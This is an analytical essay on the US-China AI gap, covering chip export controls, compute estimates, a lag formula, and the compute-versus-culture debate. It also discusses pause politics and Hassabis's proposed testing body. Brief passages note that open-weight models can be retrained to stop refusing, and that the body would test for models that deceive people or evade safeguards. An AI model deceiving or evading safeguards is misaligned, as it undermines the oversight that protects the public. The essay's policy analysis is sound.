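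Culture and resources are hard to separate even in Hassabis's own example, DeepMind. In an interview for the Nobel Prize website, he said DeepMind had brought together experts from many fields and given them "compute resources and other things", and compared it to Bell Labs. According to Semafor, DeepMind operated for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits. Few Chinese start-ups have had a parent company that could pay for that kind of freedom.

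### The export controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, and restricted sales of the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits. When Washington tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists both among the chips made to fit the controls, along with the MI308X from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

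The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April, then announced in May that it would not enforce the Biden rule. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argued at the time that such restrictions might buy time but were no substitute for attracting talent and funding research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by contrast, criticised officials for taking months to act on chips well suited to serving users.

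In July 2025 the administration reversed its decision on the H20, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power by the measure the controls use. But in January 2026, around the time of Hassabis's interviews, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted.

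Part of the shortage was Beijing's own choice, because it wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips. The labs were still short of compute. The government was weighing long-term self-sufficiency against the labs' immediate needs, and many labs kept using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted remote access to chips, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau says the rule should prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China and companies with a Chinese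 parent, such as a Singaporean subsidiary.

The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many chips with the same rating. Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because data centres that share their workload over a network count as one.

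Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The Business Times reported in late November that some Asian data centres were already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand.

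### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, this means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit ignores differences in memory, connections and software, so it can overstate what a large group of Chinese chips can do in practice.

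Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

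If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, counting them raises its share of the world's AI compute by half, to about 7.5 per cent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over two thirds, or about nine times as much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also puts the American advantage at nine to one. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

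Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. If the median estimate is right, most smuggled chips must therefore have come by other routes or at other times. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently.

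Renting chips adds a lot more compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives a forecast that Chinese companies will have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast appeared three weeks before the new rule. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

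A second ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese companies needed about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power for their products and research. A colleague of the writer had reached nearly the same figure by counting chips. The two didn't share their results beforehand, which is reassuring, but the article acknowledges that the demand estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

Chinese chipmakers can't yet fill the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its access to manufacturing technology.

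Huawei's own data centres are also small by American standards. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI, but only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but it is of limited use without better chips.

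### How a shortage slows a lab

**Smaller training runs.** Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. For DeepSeek V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. A lab with a tenth of the compute has to either reduce N × D tenfold, for example by using a model and a training text each about a third of the size, or train for longer. V3 took about 57 days to train on 2,048 chips. Ten times as many chips could have done the work in less than six days, or trained a model with ten times the compute in the same time.

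Zhipu shows how a lab can work around this. Its delayed GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If so, better engineering partly made up for the smaller size, though Zhipu still wanted the larger model.

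**Less compute means fewer experiments.** Developers try out most ideas on small models before a large training run, and most ideas fail. Parrack points out that more compute lets a lab run more experiments in parallel. If each experiment had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a major discovery, a lab that ran 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one, compared with just under 10 per cent for a lab that ran ten.

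A shortage of compute slows copying much less than inventing, because a follower can skip the failed ideas and test only the one that worked. So even if their researchers were just as bold as Hassabis's, Chinese labs short of compute would stay within months of the frontier but rarely advance it, which is the pattern he described.

A shortage of chips leaves labs with less capacity for users, because a model on sale needs the same chips as research. Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026, the month it announced Kimi K3. Turning customers away also leaves less money for future chips, and Chinese companies already earn far less than their American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers have combined AI revenue of about $11 billion a year, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, according to Elliot Stewart's summary in the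 group's newsletter.

RAND argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, and this explains how China can produce an excellent model despite them. A company can collect enough chips for one run by delaying other work, but not enough to do research, train models and serve millions of users at the same time.

### From compute to months

A simple formula gives the lag that a shortage of compute should cause. It uses *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A lab that doubles its chips and halves the computing its methods need has four times as much effective compute.

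Suppose the leaders have R times as much effective compute as the followers, and both sides' grows G-fold every year. The followers will have G^t times their present amount after t years, so they reach the leaders' present level when G^t = R. Solving for t gives

lag = ln R / ln G years.

If R is 10 and G is 6, the lag is 2.30 / 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If G is 24, it is about nine months. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leaders were at the followers' level more recently.

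Chip supply and better methods both contribute to G. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Patel and colleagues cited estimates for DeepSeek that put the yearly gain from better methods at four- to tenfold. Multiplying these yearly factors gives a G of about 13 to 33.

| Leaders' advantage in compute (R) | G = 6 | G = 13 | G = 24 | G = 33 |
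|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 7 times | 13 months | 9 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 22 months | 17 months | 16 months |

The column for G = 6 assumes that methods improve but the supply of chips doesn't, so it is too pessimistic for the past few years. With a compute ratio between seven and ten and current growth rates, the lag should be about seven to 11 months. Stewart reports another figure in the same range, a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of running, though not training, models at a given level of performance.

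The measured lag by Epoch AI's rule was nine months in January 2026 and had averaged seven since 2023, so the formula fits that period well. It fits the rest of 2026 less well. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months in April and six in June, and Raschka estimated about three in December. With G at 24, the expected lag is six months if the leaders have about five times as much effective compute, and three months if they have little more than twice as much.

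Something must therefore have made up for part of the compute shortage, and distillation is an obvious candidate. If it cuts the computing Chinese labs need by two thirds, a tenfold disadvantage becomes 3.3-fold and the predicted lag falls from nine months to between four and five. Published research and Moonshot's decision to build an unusually large model probably helped too. Chinese labs have done better than expected given their compute, so there is little need for a cultural explanation of the lag.

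The formula treats a country's chips as if they belonged to one lab, but both China and the United States divide them among many companies and uses. It also assumes that both sides have equally good methods, give the same share of their chips to training, and increase their compute at the same rate. Epoch AI's data contradict the last assumption, since China's share of the world's compute has fallen.

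The lag grows if the leaders' compute grows faster than the followers'. If the leaders' effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the followers' only 12-fold, a tenfold advantage becomes twentyfold after a year, and the lag grows from nine months to 11. Even a constant tenfold advantage would matter more if AI did more of the research. Parrack argues that chips will then increasingly replace researchers, so that having more compute will be like having more and faster research staff.

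### The case for compute

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at under 20 per cent. TechCentral.ie reports that he had in mind the gap in computing infrastructure, which he estimated at 10 to 100 times. He also said that most of his team's computing power went into serving customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to the next generation of research.

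Lin's lower figure is close to the estimates by Parrack and Wang. A ratio of 100 seems too high for the two countries as a whole, and would produce a lag of well over a year. But it could be about right for research computing, if a Chinese company has a tenth of the chips and must use most of them to serve customers. Lin had some reason to stress the shortage, since it reflected better on his team than a lack of ideas would. But people who run a lab also know best which experiments they had to give up.

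At the same Beijing conference in January, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was more hopeful that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years. But Reuters reported that he too named production capacity, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, as a main bottleneck.

Moonshot's forecast is that losing all its overseas computing would at least double the time between its major releases, which also suggests that chips hold it back. If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, a lab that loses half its chips needs twice as long. The formula gives a milder result for China as a whole, where halving compute would double R and add about two and a half months to the lag. Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed people and describes only one company, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry.

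Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of chips to both export controls and a lack of capital, especially for start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have much less compute than American ones. But the amount of smuggling suggests that many of them had money for more chips than they could legally buy.

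### The case for culture

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made much the same criticism as Hassabis. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that people often spoke of a one- or two-year gap between Chinese and American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. If that didn't change, he said, China would always be a follower. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence, and the knowledge of how to organise talented people for innovation, more than they lacked capital.

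This is better evidence than Hassabis's opinion, because Liang knew Chinese companies from the inside and had nothing to gain from praising American ones. But he was also explaining why DeepSeek was different, which helped him recruit ambitious researchers. In the same interview he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power for the same result, with a factor of two from less efficient model designs and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. With G at 24, a fourfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about five months.

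The history of the Transformer also supports Hassabis. Google's researchers trained the largest version in their 2017 paper in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips. Many Chinese companies and universities could have afforded that, even with many failed experiments. Keller Jordan also developed Muon on small models. If the breakthroughs Hassabis has in mind can begin with so little computing power, a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why Chinese labs haven't made one.

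But even in 2017, Google had an advantage because it could quickly test a promising design in commercial products and much larger models. Reasoning models were also more expensive to develop than the Transformer, since they need large-scale reinforcement learning. Developing a new paradigm may require many more chips today than it did in 2017.

"Culture" can mean a company's habits or a whole country's, and the evidence that a national mentality holds Chinese labs back is especially weak. The four researchers who introduced residual connections were Chinese and worked in Beijing, but for Microsoft. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers now work in American labs, attracted by higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to more compute. If they do original work there, the difference comes from their workplace and resources rather than their upbringing.

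### What could tell them apart

Mistral is a useful comparison because it is a Western company with far fewer chips than Google or OpenAI. If mentality were the main obstacle, Mistral should have produced more original methods than DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it borrowed several of its most important methods from China. This supports the compute explanation, although a single company could be unusual for other reasons.

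However, some companies with plenty of chips have also fallen behind, so management, talent and priorities must matter too. Google trailed Anthropic and OpenAI for most of 2026 despite having more compute than all of China, according to Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in December, further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Amazon was offering a cheap open-weight model and may not have been aiming for the top.

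Comparisons between Chinese labs give some support to both explanations. ByteDance and Alibaba earn much more from AI than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has published more of the methods that other companies have adopted. This suggests that a lab's culture matters even among companies under the same export controls. However, DeepSeek's best-known inventions reduce the memory and computing that a model needs, and a lab short of chips has the most reason to look for such savings. ByteDance may also have good methods that it keeps secret.

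A better test would compare discoveries by how much computing they required. If Chinese labs match American labs with similar numbers of researchers on discoveries that required little computing, but make few that required a lot, compute is the likely obstacle. A shortage of both kinds would favour Hassabis's explanation. However, American labs now publish so little that outsiders can't count their discoveries or find out how much computing their failed attempts used.

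The rule of 19 November provides another test. It should hurt labs that rent most of their computing abroad more than those with their own chips in China, while any national mentality would affect both groups equally. If only the renters slow down in 2027, that will be strong evidence that compute determines how closely a lab can follow the frontier. It would be weaker evidence about what causes breakthroughs, which are too rare for one year without them to mean much. Several years in which Chinese labs had as much compute as their American competitors would be more informative. If they still only followed, Hassabis's explanation would look much stronger.

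## Why does the size of the gap matter?

Several policy arguments depend on how far behind China is. A lead of a few months gives American labs little time to slow down for safety, and gives governments little time to prepare before anyone can download a model with dangerous capabilities. But Hassabis's estimate of six months is rarely the right number for these decisions. How long American labs could pause without losing their lead depends on how long Chinese labs would take to match today's American models, which is probably more than six months. The danger from open-weight models depends on how good they are at hacking or biology, not on their general ability. The size of the gap does little to resolve the dispute over chip sales, because both sides cite it.

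### How long could American labs pause?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei.

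Amodei is more cautious about a complete pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Hassabis took almost the same position in Davos. Both assume that if only American labs stopped, Chinese labs would catch up and then pass them.

The lag measures how long the leaders took to cover the distance, so it doesn't show how long Chinese labs would need to catch up if the leaders paused. Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the difference. The best Chinese score rose by about ten points in ten months, from 145.3 for Qwen3-Max in September 2025 to a provisional 155.5 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The American record rose about twice as fast between April and November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. At a point a month, Chinese labs would match Fable 5.2 in early 2028, about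 15 months after Anthropic released it, whereas Kimi K3's lag on the same index was only about five months.

Fifteen months is too long to plan on, because the figure is extrapolated from a provisional score and Chinese labs have sometimes narrowed the gap suddenly. American labs would also want to end a pause well before a competitor caught up. But the pause would slow their competitors too, since they would have no new Western models to learn from.

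As mtslive points out in *America First*, the case for coordinating with China depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. Two of Hassabis's opinions are in tension on this point. If Chinese labs can't innovate beyond the frontier, they should slow down as they approach it, and a pause would give the West more time than he suggests. He could reply that China catching up would be bad enough, or that Chinese labs might learn to innovate once they had no one to follow.

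Rival American labs limit a single company's ability to pause more than China does. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis described a "double race", one between companies and one between countries. He called it a prisoners' dilemma, because a lab that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that doesn't. In October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of each other on Epoch AI's index, or about six weeks at the leaders' recent pace. The lead over China becomes the limit on a pause only if the American labs first agree to pause together.

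### Selling chips to China

Amodei and Hassabis also shared a stage in Davos in January, in a session the World Economic Forum (2026) later discussed on its podcast. Amodei argued that the labs couldn't slow down because America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States refused to sell them chips, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could probably work something out. In a Bloomberg interview the same week, he called selling Nvidia's H200 to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

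Jensen Huang of Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from a small gap. In November 2025 he said China was "nanoseconds behind America". He argues that export controls can't stop China, because it has plenty of good researchers and its own chipmakers. In his view, the controls only shut American companies out of a large market and push Chinese developers towards Huawei. He would rather have the world's developers depend on American technology.

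Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the labs that would buy them. They agree that China is close. Amodei concludes that chips are the main advantage America has left, while Huang concludes that withholding them has failed. Knowing the size of the gap wouldn't settle the dispute, because they disagree about how much the gap would change if China had more chips.

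Anthropic blames the small gap on chip smuggling, other evasions of the export controls and distillation, and says that acting against them now might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The formula for a lead in years, ln R / ln G, gives the compute this would require. R is the leaders' advantage in effective compute, and G is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A 12-month lead requires R to equal G, and a 24-month lead requires it to equal G². If G is 24, the leaders need 24 times as much effective compute for a 12-month lead and 576 times as much for a 24-month lead.

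The American advantage in chips is roughly tenfold. By Grunewald's estimate, almost half of China's compute is smuggled or rented abroad, so cutting off both sources would roughly double the advantage to twentyfold. If the United States also ended distillation completely, nothing would offset that advantage, and the lag would be about 11 months, or 14 if G is only 13. Perfect enforcement could therefore just about achieve the bottom of Anthropic's range, but reaching the top would also require Chinese labs to start improving more slowly than American ones.

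Amodei has the better argument for the next few years, because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia does and can't quickly replace what China would lose. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, because the sales Nvidia loses could fund a serious Chinese competitor. But Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so it evidently wants that competitor whether or not Washington allows the sales.

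### How long do safeguards protect?

A company that sells access to a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who make them. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, because users can then train the model to stop refusing. Safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public only until an open-weight model has the same dangerous capability.

Hassabis has described this spread as both a benefit and a threat. At Stanford he called it amazing that, after "a delay of just a few months", everyone could use roughly what the frontier labs had. In July he told Axios that AI-driven hacking was a series of "warning shots". He said that within 18 months the same capabilities, and much graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open-source models that no government controlled. He also expected danger from the major labs' own future models, according to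 Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how long the protection lasts. Six months after its launch, no open-weight model had matched it on Epoch AI's hacking index, so defenders had at least six months of protection, even though Chinese models were less than two months behind on some measures of general ability at the time.

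A lead of several months can be enough if defenders use the closed model to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. This is the best reply to those who think open-weight models make safeguards pointless. Fixing flaws early works well for browsers and phones, which update themselves, but less well for hospitals and power companies, which often run old equipment for years. There is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a biological weapon.

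Washington first responded by restricting American models. According to Axios, an export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI avoided the same treatment by initially limiting GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. A week after GPT-5.6's public release, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to let anyone download it.

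*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes an American policy debate over how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The answers can conflict. Tighter limits on American models give foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese ones, and a US ban on Chinese models wouldn't stop a criminal elsewhere from downloading the weights. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Kahn (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping signalled continued support for open-source AI the same week.

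### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his own answer, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, two days before Kimi K3 appeared. It proposes a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Testers would look for skill in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

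Thomas (2026) had already suggested a FINRA for AI in April, and Google adopted a version in June, so Hassabis was partly arguing for his employer's policy. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella quickly praised the plan, and within a week the US government was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body of their own, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

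Hassabis doesn't name China in the essay, but his rules could apply to any frontier model "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Chinese companies would then face the same delay in the American market, which answers the complaint that testing would take a month off American companies' short lead. The labs could also keep developing their next models during the review.

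The body would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores, regularly update the threshold, and exempt weaker models. If the threshold rises with the best American models, a Chinese model six months behind could be exempt even if it has the dangerous skills that the body was testing for half a year earlier. A fixed threshold for each dangerous skill would avoid this. Even then, a rule about the American market would bind companies that host a Chinese model for American customers, but not someone who downloads it abroad.

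Other lab leaders want different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with Amodei's federal agency, which could block a release from the first day, and with Altman's international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman would offer access to frontier models and markets in return for compliance. His plan depends most on a large gap, because a country has less reason to accept conditions for an American model if it can download one nearly as good for free.

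### Can the two countries cooperate?

Since January, Hassabis has mostly spoken about China as a country whose labs any safety agreement would have to include. At a London event in April, he counted "China as well, and the Chinese labs" among those who would decide how AI turned out (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He wanted more international coordination on safety but thought geopolitics made it very hard. At Stanford he still hoped for some cooperation, and in July he called his American body a starting point for shared international standards.

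Amodei favours a narrower group, at least for some purposes. At a lunch during the G7 summit in France in June, he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI rules. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that a source told CNBC Amodei wanted the coalition's cooperation on chips and access to frontier models to exclude China. Excluding China can be consistent with his call for a global freeze, because Anthropic argues that a longer lead would also help it talk to Chinese experts about safety.

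The opposite is at least as plausible. A freeze that kept every lab at its present level would make the American lead permanent, and a larger lead would make that a worse deal for China. China could more easily accept a common ceiling, because its labs could catch up to it, but the United States would have to give up its lead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has already concluded that the September calls for a slowdown were an attempt to maintain market dominance, pointing out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. Its criticism of their behaviour was fair, though a company can want both safety and market share.

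Neither government seemed eager to negotiate. Experts told Forlini (2026) that Trump and Xi were unlikely to agree to an AI slowdown at their meeting that month. The Times of Israel reported that Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

Britain may provide another opening when it takes over the G20 presidency, since the G20, unlike the G7, includes China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the 2027 agenda and has called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis shared Burnham's statement on 1 December and said he looked forward to working with governments.

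### Adoption, cost and total computing power

Some analysts think the lead in months gets too much attention. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, disputes Anthropic's assumption that countries will put new capabilities to use almost at once. It also mocks the idea of a decisive two-year window, because people in the field have said for years that transformative AI is two years away. If armies, factories and hospitals take a decade to reorganise around a technology, a country that gets it six months later but adopts it faster will come out ahead.

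Anthropic's strongest counterexample is hacking, because software that finds flaws is useful as soon as it works. Its examples of autonomous targeting and drone swarms are weaker, because an army also needs drones, training and commanders who trust the system. Premature forecasts in the past don't show that the current forecasts of a two-year window are wrong, especially after the progress of 2026.

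Cost matters for the same reason as adoption. When either of two models can do the work, a business will usually choose the cheaper one, and Chinese labs were already winning customers this way in August. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument. According to The Decoder, its favourable scenario for 2028 includes promoting exports of American AI infrastructure as well as a longer lead.

Total computing power could matter more than either the lead or the price. If Chinese and American models were equally good but the United States had nine times as many chips, it could run about nine times as many copies at once. That would be a large advantage in research, cyber defence or any other work that can be divided among many copies.
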